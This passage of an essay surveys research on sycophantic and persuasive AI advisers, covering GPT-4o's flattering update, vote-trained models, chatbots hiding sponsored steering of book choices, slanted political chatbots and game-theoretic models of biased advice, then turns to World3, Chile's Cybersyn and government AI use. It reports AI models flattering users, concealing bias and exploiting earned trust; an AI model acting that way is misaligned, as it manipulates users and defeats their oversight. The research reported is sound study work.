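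Shapira and colleagues show that light training increases sycophancy if answers that endorse users' false beliefs earn higher rewards on average than answers that correct them, and reduces it if they earn lower ones. The size of the change is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model agreed before this training. The change is therefore largest when p is one half and close to zero when the model almost always or almost never agreed. For example, training can increase agreement more on a disputed question about taxation than on a question about the capital of France.

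Replacing human raters with language models does not remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model turn values such as supportiveness and social harmony into grading instructions, then trained a small version of Llama on the grades. Instructions that emphasised a value produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that suppressed it. The team had picked values likely to increase such agreement, and values chosen at random increased it in some cases and reduced it in others. The experiment therefore shows a possible cause but not how common it is.

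The largest effect they measured came after training, from placing a profile of the user directly before the question. This raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models. Even a conversation with a different person raised it, but a long analytical text lowered it slightly.

Several of these causes may have combined in an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward,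 which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The checks before release had the same weakness as the training. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also liked the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. In its first statement, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

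OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs-up reward from that of other factors. The instructions given to the model may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker claimed to have extracted them before and after the withdrawal and found changes that could explain the flattery. OpenAI first tried to fix the problem by changing those instructions. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune that the model's behaviour clearly contradicted OpenAI's written specification, which has a section against sycophancy.

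Commercial pressure won't necessarily make assistants ever more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants disliked the more sycophantic chatbot, and suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of validation users like best. But that can still be more validation than is good for them.

### Training to win votes

An election campaign has an incentive to train a model to win votes, not just to please users. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained small versions of Qwen and Llama to write campaign statements for real candidates, based on their biographies. The model wrote two statements for each candidate, and 20 voters simulated by GPT-4o-mini picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning statements and, in a second version of the method, on the voters' comments as well. They instructed the model to stay truthful.

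The table shows results for the second version, with voters described either by a biography or by traits such as age and income. The last two columns give relative changes in the share of statements that GPT-4o flagged.

| Model | Voters described by | Votes won against the untrained model | Disinformation | Populist rhetoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Biography | 53.0% | +26.8% | +11.9% |
| Llama | Biography | 54.9% | +26.2% | +8.5% |
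| Qwen | Traits | 54.9% | +7.9% | +21.7% |
| Llama | Traits | 57.1% | +2.0% | +16.8% |

Populist rhetoric increased with both audiences, but the evidence on disinformation is weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. The percentages also describe small changes in rare events. For Llama with the biographical voters, flagged disinformation rose from 5.1 to 6.4 per cent of statements. With the other audience, the average change in disinformation across both models and both methods was zero. It is debatable whether more populism is a fault, and El and Zou accept that it can reflect genuine public feeling.

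The simulated voters saw the statements but not the biographies, so they could not penalise an invented achievement. El and Zou note that real people can draw on outside knowledge and might discourage such inventions. They tested only their sales experiment on people. In 520 of 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's. The training therefore made the descriptions more appealing to human readers too, at least for electronics, but nobody has shown the same for campaign statements. In simulation, the same sales training had also raised the share of misleading descriptions from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent.

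### Persuading Bob and helping Bob

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a general reason to expect such results in *What failure looks like* (2019). Someone who wants to convince Bob to vote for Alice can try many arguments and see which work, or build a model that predicts how Bob will react and search for the words that win him over. But Christiano argues that one cannot use trial and error to help Bob find out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because that takes an understanding of why a course of action would turn out well.

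Christiano argues that machine learning widens the gap because it can test an enormous number of strategies against any target that developers can measure quickly. He expects the same in government. A legislature that judges laws by whether they seem to address problems will get better at writing laws that seem to address them, and reported crime can fall without actual crime falling. People will notice some of these failures and choose better measures, but he fears that the systems will eventually become too complex for people to keep doing so, and that there may be no moment when everyone recognises that something has gone wrong.

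The first part of the argument has held up well. Researchers have since trained models to persuade by the method it describes, using the listener's change of opinion as the measure. But the claim that trial and error cannot help Bob is too strong, because some of that help can be measured. A developer could test whether Bob knows more about Alice's record after the conversation, or ask him a year later whether he regrets his vote. These measures are slower and less complete than a change of opinion, so persuasion is still easier to train.

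The long-term forecast is more contested. In the discussion below the essay, Christiano wrote that people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that he expected one of two extremes. He thought people with fairly well-behaved AI would quickly use it to build better AI and undo most manipulation of this kind, while people who had lost the power to undo it would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. The outcome depends partly on whether machines that help people check advice improve as fast as machines that make advice appealing.

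### Better raters, checkable rewards and calibration

Developers could hire better raters if hurried ones reward the wrong things. The GPT-4o testers show that experts can notice what ordinary users miss, and the contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment suggests that what a model learns depends partly on who the raters are and what task they receive. But raters' expertise may matter less than how much time they have. Wen and colleagues recruited experienced evaluators, who still accepted most of the wrong answers about the passages, while the correct answers to those questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit.

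An economist who has an afternoon to check an answer about a rent cap can catch a misquoted study or a forecast that ignores how landlords respond. But they can't check what the cap will do in ten years, however long they spend, and economists who disagree about that will reward different answers. Experts may also favour the style of presentation their own profession admires.

Developers could also reward success instead of approval. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness, accuracy improved and the models' errors misled people far less often. The check has to be thorough, since a model rewarded for passing two simple tests produced programs that passed such tests without necessarily being correct. Shapira and colleagues point out that when a reward tracks correctness directly, any advantage for agreement is a mistake in the design of the check, which developers can look for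 and fix. They also propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from an ordinary reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level. However, their definition of sycophancy concerns false beliefs, and people dispute which beliefs are false on many political questions.

Developers can reward a model for correct answers when those answers can be checked, as with tax calculations and short-term forecasts. When a policy takes years to show its full effects, they would have to reward early signs of success, which can be misleading. In the first year of a rent cap, for example, sitting tenants pay less, but any fall in building appears later. A model trained on first-year results would learn to recommend rent caps whether or not they work in the long run.

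Developers can also train a model to state how sure it is. A model is calibrated if the things it calls 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. One way to encourage this is to penalise the squared difference between the stated probability, p, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is q, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

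which is smallest when p = q. For an event with a true probability of 70 per cent, an honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.21, while a confident "95 per cent" has one of 0.27. Unlike a rater who likes certainty, this rule makes exaggeration costly.

A calibrated forecast isn't necessarily useful, because a model can be calibrated by giving the long-run average every time. Calibration also doesn't settle how to weigh tenants' interests against newcomers'. The penalty can only be calculated from an outcome, and policy advice often has none to check, even after a long wait. If a model predicts that a rent cap would probably reduce building by a tenth and the council therefore rejects the cap, nobody will ever learn whether the prediction was right.

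## Whose aims the advice serves

A machine can forecast a policy's effects accurately and still recommend the wrong policy for the person asking, if it ranks those effects by someone else's standards. Good addressed this with his condition that the machines be properly "motivated", but he did not say whose aims they should have.

Suppose a household asks a chatbot where to put £20,000 of savings. An adviser that serves the recipient recommends whatever best fits the household's plans. An adviser that serves its owner or a sponsor recommends a fund that pays the company a commission. An adviser with aims that nobody intended might recommend the fund the household already liked, because post-training rewarded answers that people approve of. All three could write equally polished answers and might even name the same fund, so the household can learn little about the adviser's aims from one answer.

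A machine can have an aim in this sense without having feelings, as Good pointed out with his example of homing missiles. Its recommendations only need to keep favouring the same result when the questions and users change. In politics it can also be unclear whom the advice is for. If a mayor asks for a budget, one that helps the mayor win re-election may not help the city.

### What a biased adviser can credibly convey

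In what economists call cheap talk, an informed adviser whose interests may differ from the listener's can say anything without penalty, and the listener cannot verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such an adviser can convey to a listener who knows that their interests differ.

In a simple case, a ministry chooses how much to spend on a hiring subsidy, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best amount for the ministry, m, is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, and only the adviser knows it. The ministry spends y and loses (y − m)². The adviser loses (y − m − b)², where b is its bias. With b = 0.1, the adviser always wants the ministry to spend 0.1 more than m.

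The adviser cannot credibly report an exact figure. If the ministry believed its figures, it would add 0.1 to each. A ministry that expected this would subtract 0.1, so the adviser would add 0.2, and so on. But a vague message can be credible. Say the adviser reports only "low" when m is below some cut, c, and "high" when it is above. The ministry then does best to spend the middle of the range, which is c/2 after "low" and (1 + c)/2 after "high". For the adviser to have no reason to lie, the amount it prefers at the cut, c + b, must lie halfway between those two:

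c + b = (c/2 + (1 + c)/2) / 2, which gives c = 1/2 − 2b

With a bias of 0.1, the cut between "low" and "high" is at 0.3, and the ministry spends 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". When m is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants the ministry to spend 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts. "Low" narrows m to three tenths of the scale and "high" only to seven tenths, so the adviser conveys more information when it speaks against its own interest.

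Three messages would not work at a bias of 0.1, because each range has to be 4b wider than the one below it and three such ranges would not fit on the scale. At a bias of 0.25, the cut reaches zero and the adviser can convey nothing. Crawford and Sobel prove that, under standard assumptions, credible advice always takes the form of ranges. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the proof but confirmed the theorem.

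### When the listener does not know the bias

In the model, the ministry knows how biased its adviser is. Someone who asks a chatbot about a subsidy usually doesn't know its bias, and good presentation can make a biased adviser look impartial. A ministry that wrongly believes the adviser is impartial will accept its figures and spend m + b, capped at the top of the scale. The table compares the ministry's average loss in the two situations. Without an adviser, it would spend 0.5 and lose 0.083 on average.

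| Adviser's bias | Credible messages if the ministry knows the bias | Loss if the ministry knows the bias | Loss if it thinks the adviser is impartial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| 0.25 | none | 0.083 | 0.052 |
| 0.50 | none | 0.083 | 0.167 |

When the bias is small, the deceived ministry does better than the informed one, because the informed ministry loses more information through suspicion than the slant distorts. This is one reason to rely on machine advice that is only slightly slanted. But once the bias exceeds about 0.33, the deceived ministry does worse than it would with no adviser, while an informed ministry would stop listening.

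In every row, the adviser gains from hiding its bias. At a bias of 0.1, its average loss falls from 0.041 to almost nothing. Anyone who owns an adviser and has a stake in the decision therefore has a reason to spend money making it look impartial.

People do not behave exactly as the model predicts. In an experiment with biased experts, Chung and Harbaugh found that most participants were somewhat averse to lying and that decision makers only partly discounted the experts' recommendations. They conclude that disclosing experts' incentives can improve communication but does not necessarily make their advice unbiased. A machine's reluctance to lie depends on its training and instructions, so its owner may be able to weaken that reluctance.

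### Trust earned on small matters

A listener who does not know an adviser's aims can still watch how it behaves. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a relationship in which only actions can show whether someone is reliable. An adviser becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, which can sustain a long relationship without a binding contract. But Sobel also describes situations in which the adviser gains by exploiting its reputation.

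For example, a user might ask an adviser ten small tax questions and then one about a pension. The adviser could gain £100 by misleading the user on each tax question and £50,000 by misleading them on the pension. If one bad answer would drive the user away, the adviser gains more by giving up the £1,000 and waiting for the pension question. Suppose the user initially sees a 10 per cent chance that the adviser is dishonest. If dishonest advisers misled people on half of all small questions, ten sound answers would reduce that chance to about 0.01 per cent. But if they behave well until the stakes are high, the chance stays at 10 per cent. A good record on small questions therefore protects the user mainly against advisers that are incompetent or too impatient to wait for a larger gain.

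The same logic gives advisers a reason for restraint. In *Fool Me Once*, an experiment on joint investments, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) gave leaders private information about returns and often a larger gain from investment than their followers. Leaders sometimes refrained from advising investment even when they could have profited from it, which kept them credible. Such restraint lasts only while future trust is worth more to the adviser than the immediate gain.

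The owner of a machine adviser can build trust with an honest product and later change its instructions while keeping the same name and manner. The machine does not have to plan any of this. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) notes that major companies are experimenting with sponsored content in chatbots after describing advertising there as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". Openly labelled advertising is not a betrayal of trust, but its effect depends on whether users take the label into account.

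### Hidden sponsorship

Salvi and colleagues tested this with 2,012 American readers of e-books. Each reader chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 to receive. They used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion should have picked a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

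On the search page, sponsored books appeared near the top of the results. One version of the chatbot listed them first but described them neutrally. Three others tried to persuade people to choose them: one without further instructions, one with "Sponsored" labels and an advance warning, and one with instructions to hide what it was doing. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books each participant named that were sponsored, averaged over all participants, with people who noticed no bias scored as zero.

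| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot, persuasion with labels and warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People chose sponsored options about as often with a chatbot as with a search page, but nearly three times as often when the chatbot was instructed to persuade them. Only 22.3 per cent of people in the ordinary persuasion group noticed any bias, and this fell to 14.6 per cent when the chatbot concealed it. The chatbot persuaded fewer people when concealing its bias, because it had to promote the sponsored options less strongly.

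The labels and the warning had no statistically reliable effect. But the data are also compatible with a fall of about 12 percentage points, and the labelled group took part two weeks after the group without labels, so this result doesn't show that labels don't work. Still, more than half of the people who knew about the sponsorship picked a sponsored book, far more than the 20 per cent expected if they had ignored the advice. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments. In the study by DiGiuseppe and Robison, a warning did weaken ChatGPT's influence, but by little more than a quarter.

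The models rarely made outright false claims about the books. They wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on the others, and tended to add caveats about the other books or describe them flatly. Playing down the alternatives in this way predicted that a user would choose the sponsored book better than praising it did, although the researchers did not assign these techniques at random. A user who checked every statement about the recommended book could therefore miss the slant, because much of it was in what the chatbot wrote about the other books.

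It is less clear that the advice hurt anyone. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were as good as the rest, and people who could swap their book for one dollar kept it about equally often in every group. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups. When books cost less than ten dollars, a sponsor can steer the choice without making it much worse. The same influence would cost users more if it steered them towards a pension fund with high fees.

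### A slanted adviser and a city budget

The experiment closest to political advice is older and smaller. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States. Each used a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, which hidden instructions made liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants acted as a mayor and divided a city's remaining funds among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They discussed their plan with the chatbot and then settled the final budget.

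Participants moved their budgets towards the chatbot's politics, even when they belonged to the other party. The table gives the average change from first to final budget, in percentage points of the funds.

| Participants and chatbot | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

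The changes differed reliably from those with the neutral chatbot only in education and veterans' services for the Democrats, and only in education and public safety for the Republicans.

About 54 per cent of the people who used a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased, but Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognising the bias reduced the chatbot's influence. They warn that the sample may have been too small to detect a difference. People also judged the bias after the conversation, so those who noticed it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Participants who said they knew more than most people about AI were slightly less affected on some measures, but this was also only a correlation.

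The chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques whatever their politics, but stressed different aspects of the budget. The conservative one wrote more about security and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one more about an equitable society. A mayor could reasonably consider either concern. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of AI persuasion, gives selective use of facts as an example of why there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion.

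In a separate task, participants learned about obscure policies from the same chatbots. On two policies that liberals tend to support, multifamily housing and a wildlife law called the Lacey Act, even the neutral chatbot moved members of both parties towards the liberal position. The researchers had not intended this. The shift may reflect a slant in GPT-3.5, or people may like these policies better once they know what they are. It is difficult to tell which, because there is no agreed definition of a neutral explanation.

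### Slanted advice without false statements

In cheap-talk models, the adviser can lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts these with models in which the adviser can withhold information but not lie. A rule against false statements helps less than one might hope, because the adviser can still choose what to tell the listener.

In an invented case, developers propose 100 housing projects to a council, and 30 of them would succeed. A failure costs the council as much as a success gains it, so it funds a project only if success is at least as likely as failure. Without advice it funds none, and with an honest adviser it funds the 30 good ones. But the developers hire an adviser whose published test passes all 30 good projects and 30 of the 70 bad ones. A project that passes has an even chance of success, just enough for the council to fund it. The council approves 60 projects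 and gains nothing overall, even though it understood the test and the adviser reported every result accurately.

In Bayesian persuasion, a theory that Kamenica and Gentzkow published in 2011, the adviser commits in advance to a rule for revealing information, unlike in cheap talk. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) uses the theory to build a training environment in which one language model tries to move another along a seven-point scale of agreement. DeepSeek-R1, the best persuader tested, moved a small Llama model by 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds. Reinforcement learning that rewarded moving the listener raised an even smaller Llama's effect over three rounds of persuasion from 0.21 to 0.38 points. The trained model also did better against listeners that were not used in its training.

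These results show that a developer can train for slant cheaply, but they are weak evidence of how people would respond. The only human check asked 45 participants whether the listener's changes of mind looked reasonable. The choice of listener also mattered much more than the training, since the untrained persuader moved one listener, a Mistral model, by 1.34 points over three rounds. A person might be harder to move than any of these listeners, or might react to different arguments.

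### Aims that nobody intended

An adviser can also acquire a slant that neither its owner nor its users want. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, describes how this might happen in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), which draws heavily on Carl Shulman's ideas. She also discusses propaganda and advertising, but her main claim is that ordinary commercial training could produce persuasive systems even if nobody intended to build them.

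Like Christiano, Barnes starts from the point that persuasion is quicker to measure than correctness. She calculates that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour. Systems trained on simple customer feedback will therefore tend to tell people what they want to hear and strengthen their existing beliefs. People will spend far more time with such assistants than they ever spent with a canvasser, so the assistants' influence could resemble that of an opinionated spouse. In the worst case, ideologies that spread aggressively would lose fewer followers, groups would shut themselves off from one another, and societies would get worse at correcting their mistakes.

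Trust plays the same part in Barnes's argument as in Sobel's model, but nobody in hers is scheming. She imagines an assistant that gives correct answers on everyday matters its user can check. The user comes to rely on it more than on friends for questions the user can't check, and lets it filter the news. If its training rewarded accuracy on the questions the user can check and approval on the others, its good record would lead the user to trust it where it was least reliable.

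Later evidence best supports the early steps, since models trained to persuade and assistants that flatter their users now exist. There is less support so far for the prediction that such assistants will reinforce people's beliefs, because the ordinary chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann tested brought opposing views closer together.

Barnes argues that persuasion need not be permanent if people return to the adviser before the effect wears off, but this claim about long exposure remains largely untested. The British experiments showed the effect of a single conversation wearing off, but did not test daily use. The last step, from persuaded individuals to closed ideological groups, has the least evidence because it depends on how schools, governments and rival companies respond.

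Barnes gives several reasons to doubt the threat she describes. Humans evolved among others who tried to manipulate them, so they should not be easy for strangers to manipulate. Political campaigns had small effects at best when she wrote, and only about 5 per cent of Americans switched their leaning between the two main parties from 2011 to 2017. She also thought earlier fears about social media had probably been exaggerated. She gave a 30 per cent chance that an assistant like the one she describes would be technically possible at least a year before machines capable of long-term strategic planning, and called her numbers "very made-up". She guessed that the threat was perhaps a tenth as large as the threat from more standard failures to give AI systems the right aims.

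### Misleading advice without a motive

Machine advice can mislead people even if the machine has no aims of its own. A model that knows too little about housing will give bad advice on rent caps whatever its training rewarded, and a campaign can use an obedient model to mislead voters. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, speculative by its own description, discusses the second case and quotes Wei Dai, who expects systems that will produce the most convincing argument for any conclusion and audience a user enters. The essay then asks whether people already live in a world where taking arguments at face value is a weakness. In such a world, they would ignore clever arguments from strangers and judge the speaker instead.

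Bad advice does not prove a bad motive. The cause affects how to fix the advice, though the user who follows it suffers the same loss either way. Better data and more capable models should reduce errors from ignorance, but they would help an adviser that serves a sponsor do so more effectively, because it would have more true facts to select from. Combining users' judgements does not remove a slant either, because all users share the error.

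The sceptic can also argue that competition helps expose slanted advice. If a sponsored chatbot disparages a good pension fund, rival chatbots may recommend the fund, and their makers profit from exposing the slant. Not every user has to notice it, since one journalist or competitor can put the same thousand questions to several chatbots and publish the differences. But this comparison won't reveal a slant that all the chatbots share because of approval training or a common sponsor. Users must also be willing to listen to the result, and Barnes expects that fear of manipulation by other machines could lead people to listen only to sources that share their ideology.

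## Machine advice in government: cases and the question of authority

People who distrust a chatbot can ask another one or ignore them all, but they lose that choice when a minister or official consults one on their behalf to set policy. They suffer the consequences if the advice is bad, and even if it is good, they may ask why it should govern them.

Governments faced both problems long before language models existed. In the early 1970s, a team in the United States used a computer model to argue that the world's population and economy should stop growing, and Chile's government began building a computer system to help it run its nationalised industries.

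### *The Limits to Growth*

In March 1972 the Club of Rome, a circle of scientists, intellectuals and industrialists, published a short book by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The book warned that the growth of population and industry would end in collapse within a hundred years, and it called for a deliberate, controlled end to that growth. The warning came from World3, a computer model covering the years 1900 to 2100.

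World3 keeps account of stocks such as people, farmland, factories and natural resources. At each step it updates every stock by the same rule:

new level = old level + time step × (inflow − outflow)

For population, the inflow is births and the outflow is deaths. Both depend on factors such as food and pollution, which depend in turn on the size of the population. In the standard run, resources run out by the middle of the twenty-first century, and industry, food and population then decline steeply. Doubling the initial resources does not prevent the decline, because greater industrial output leads to runaway pollution a few decades later.

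*Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012) reports on its columnist's line-by-line rewrite of the program. Only 33 of the model's roughly 150 equations deal with stocks and flows, which must balance. Most of the others state how one thing affects another, and the model needs more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values.

In World3, for example, life expectancy depends on nutrition, health services, pollution and crowding. If life expectancy is normally 70 years and all four conditions fall to 80 per cent of normal, averaging their effects gives 56 years, while multiplying them gives about 29. World3 multiplies them, with a floor of 20 years and a ceiling of 80. A modeller could defend either rule, but few readers of the book knew that the modellers had made this choice.

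Officials and politicians accepted the warning in *The Limits to Growth* more readily than its remedy. *Towards The Limits to Growth?* (Seefried, 2011) traces the book's reception in Britain and West Germany. Alan Cottrell, chief scientific adviser to the British government, had already called the method behind it "the most important development of its kind since Keynes' General Theory". Britain set up a committee of several ministries to study future world trends, partly in response to an earlier book on the same method. The committee worried about population growth in developing countries and Britain's dependence on imported food and raw materials, but its work included no criticism of economic growth. In West Germany, the minister Erhard Eppler welcomed the book enthusiastically. The chancellor, Willy Brandt, accepted that some kinds of growth did damage, but he thought the slogan of zero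 growth mocked people in poverty.

Presentation clearly helped. Seefried argues that the computer simulations gave the scenario a "quasi mathematical validity" in the eyes of people who believed in planning, and that the book was short, readable and full of figures. According to the Club of Rome's *How to change the paradigm*, a planned meeting of a few dozen scientists turned into a "glitzy affair" for hundreds of dignitaries and the world's press. The best-seller was a non-technical summary, and the full program appeared in a technical volume two years later. But the computer was only part of the reason for the book's success. Many readers already doubted that growth was good for society or nature, and the book gave them scientific support.

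A research group at the University of Sussex accused the MIT team of "computer fetishism", by which it meant treating a model as more valid than the assumptions people had put into it. Economists objected that the model left out prices, which rise when a material becomes scarce and encourage people to find substitutes. Argentinian scientists objected to the aims of the advice as much as to its accuracy. They argued that an end to growth would preserve Western dominance and deny poorer countries the chance to grow, and they built a rival world model.

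The MIT team said its graphs showed tendencies and were not exact predictions. American Scientist points out that the book nevertheless makes blunt statements about the future, and that Jay Forrester, who invented the method, advised a congressional committee that governments should curb investment in industry and food production to slow population growth. The article calls the model "more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument". It contrasts World3 with climate models, which use similar accounting but rely on decades of carefully checked measurements, well-understood physics and published estimates of error. Both kinds of model run on computers, so a minister cannot use that fact to decide which deserves belief.

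World3 still has defenders. One comparison with data for 1970 to 2000 reported a close match, though it could not test the collapse, which comes later in the standard run. Jacobs and Likaj (2022) regret that mainstream economists widely dismissed the report. Dismissing a forecast can also be a mistake, and waiting to see whether it comes true cannot settle the matter, because, as Seefried notes, the forecasts themselves prompted people to act. Dubarle had seen this difficulty in 1948.

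### Chile's operations room

Salvador Allende became president of Chile in 1970 and had brought more than 150 enterprises under state control by the end of 1971. The agency responsible for them had never managed the country's most important industries. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer there, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics to business. Medina recounts in *Project Cybersyn* how the two assembled a team to build a system consisting of a network of telex machines linking factories to the government, software that looked for unusual changes in production, a simulator of the economy, and an operations room.

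The system's advice took the form of alerts. If a factory's output left its normal range, the software flagged it and the staff told its manager. If the manager did not solve the problem within a set time, the alert was to move up the hierarchy until it reached a panel in the operations room. The delay was supposed to protect each factory's independence. But according to Shalizi's notes, also titled *Project Cybersyn* (2022), which draw on Medina's book, the staff in practice told the manager and the central office at the same time.

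The room may be the closest anyone has come to building Good's box. It was hexagonal and wood-panelled, with seven white-shelled swivel chairs that had geometric buttons in their armrests. Medina explains in *How to Manage a National Economy* that the screens were not connected to a computer. The buttons controlled slide projectors hidden behind the wall, which a technician looked after, and graphic designers drew the charts by hand. Medina thinks the buttons added to the "mystique of the room as a space for control". Beer urged the government to feature the project in its propaganda.

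The designers seem to have wanted the room to be usable as well as impressive. Gui Bonsiepe, who led them, came from a German design school that *Operative communication* (Vehlken, 2022) describes as concerned with "non-persuasive visual messages" such as road signs and displays on machines. The team studied viewing angles and how much text a person could read on a screen. They chose large buttons partly so that workers who could not type could still use the room.

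Allende visited the room on the last day of 1972, when summer heat had disrupted the electronics and the projectors showed the wrong slides. He told the team to keep going. In September 1973 he asked them to move the room to the presidential palace, but the military coup came a few days later. 99% Invisible's *Project Cybersyn* concludes that the finished room was never used.

The telex network, the simplest part of the project, had more effect. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used it to tell each other which roads were open and to send fuel and goods where people needed them most. Beer estimated that it carried 2,000 messages a day. Medina thinks it helped the government survive. Shalizi agrees that it gave the government time, but adds that a political compromise ended the strike and that the coordination seems to have used neither the forecasting software nor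 the room. He also found no mention in Medina's book of any decision-maker consulting the economic simulator.

### Sorting and drafting

Most of the machine assistance that governments now describe comes before anyone makes a decision. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes Consult, a tool that British officials used in a review of the water industry. The government says Consult sorted more than 50,000 public responses into themes in about two hours for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. It also estimates such tools could save 75,000 days of work a year.

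By the government's own figures, the experts would have had about 1.6 seconds for each response if they had read them all. They may have checked a sample instead. Spending two minutes on each of 660 randomly chosen responses would have let them estimate the share of misfiled responses to within about two percentage points. But a sample can easily miss an unusual response, which can matter more in a consultation than a thousand that repeat each other. If ten people had all pointed out the same overlooked danger, there would be only about a one-in-eight chance that the sample included any of their responses.

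Sorting therefore affects a decision even though the tool recommends nothing. A minister who reads a list of themes cannot weigh an argument that is missing from it, or tell from the list that anything was left out. Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, told Stokel-Walker that people still need to check whether the themes are accurate, and that officials should declare when and how they used AI. Chris Schmitz of the Hertie School is more worried about the responses themselves, because anyone can now generate thousands of plausible objections. A government that counts responses may end up giving the most weight to whoever had the best software.

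Several parliaments use similar tools. Italy's Senate uses them to group similar amendments and look for signs of filibustering, Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has an internal chatbot, and New Zealand's drafting office has tested AI for first drafts of explanatory notes. In Estonia, a member of the public used a home-made AI tool to find errors in a bill that let online casinos avoid about €2 million a month in tax. The prime minister, Kristen Michal, then encouraged parliament to try such tools. Once the faulty clause had been pointed out, lawyers could read it and see the problem, so the advice did not need an impressive presentation.

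The United States has gone further and plans to use Google's Gemini to draft supporting text for new rules as part of a drive to deregulate. American courts can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if an agency did not follow the required procedures. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute warns that officials who cut corners with AI could lose in court, and that mistakes in machine-written drafts are not always obvious.

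### Ministers and official advisers

There is less evidence about advice on what a government should do. Tech.eu reports that Peter Kyle, as Britain's technology secretary, used ChatGPT for policy advice and to ask which podcasts he should appear on. The report does not show that an answer changed a policy. His successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had not used chatbots for ministerial business since taking office in September 2025, according to a response to a freedom of information request in 2026. Both use AI privately. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion, and drew criticism for it.

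The British disclosure covers only what the two ministers typed themselves. The government expects its officials to use AI, so a minister who never opens a chatbot may still read a briefing written with AI's help. A spokesperson said ministers direct this work and concentrate on "making the final decisions".

Some governments have given machines formal titles. In March 2023 Romania's prime minister introduced ION, a system for gathering citizens' opinions, as an honorary adviser to his government. At its launch, ION spoke from a tall, mirror-like structure. In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of its cabinet from January 2026. Albania went further in September 2025 and named an AI system called Diella a minister. Romania and the Emirates announced these roles before the public had seen any of the machines' advice. A title, like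 an impressive casing, is a sign of authority but doesn't show how often a machine's advice is right.

Machine-written material can also reach a government through a consultant. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government after an academic found references to works that did not exist. A corrected version disclosed the use of a language model. The department that commissioned the report said the recommendations were unchanged. They may well have been sound, but if they did not depend on the invented references, those references only made the report look better researched to its readers.

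### Machine-written reasons for Romanian laws

A new law usually comes with an official statement of why the country needs it. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, tested how well language models could write such statements. They gave six models a description of the changes in each of 15 Romanian legislative proposals, and asked each model to act as a Romanian legislative expert and write the most likely official explanation. Each model did this five times per proposal, which produced 450 texts.

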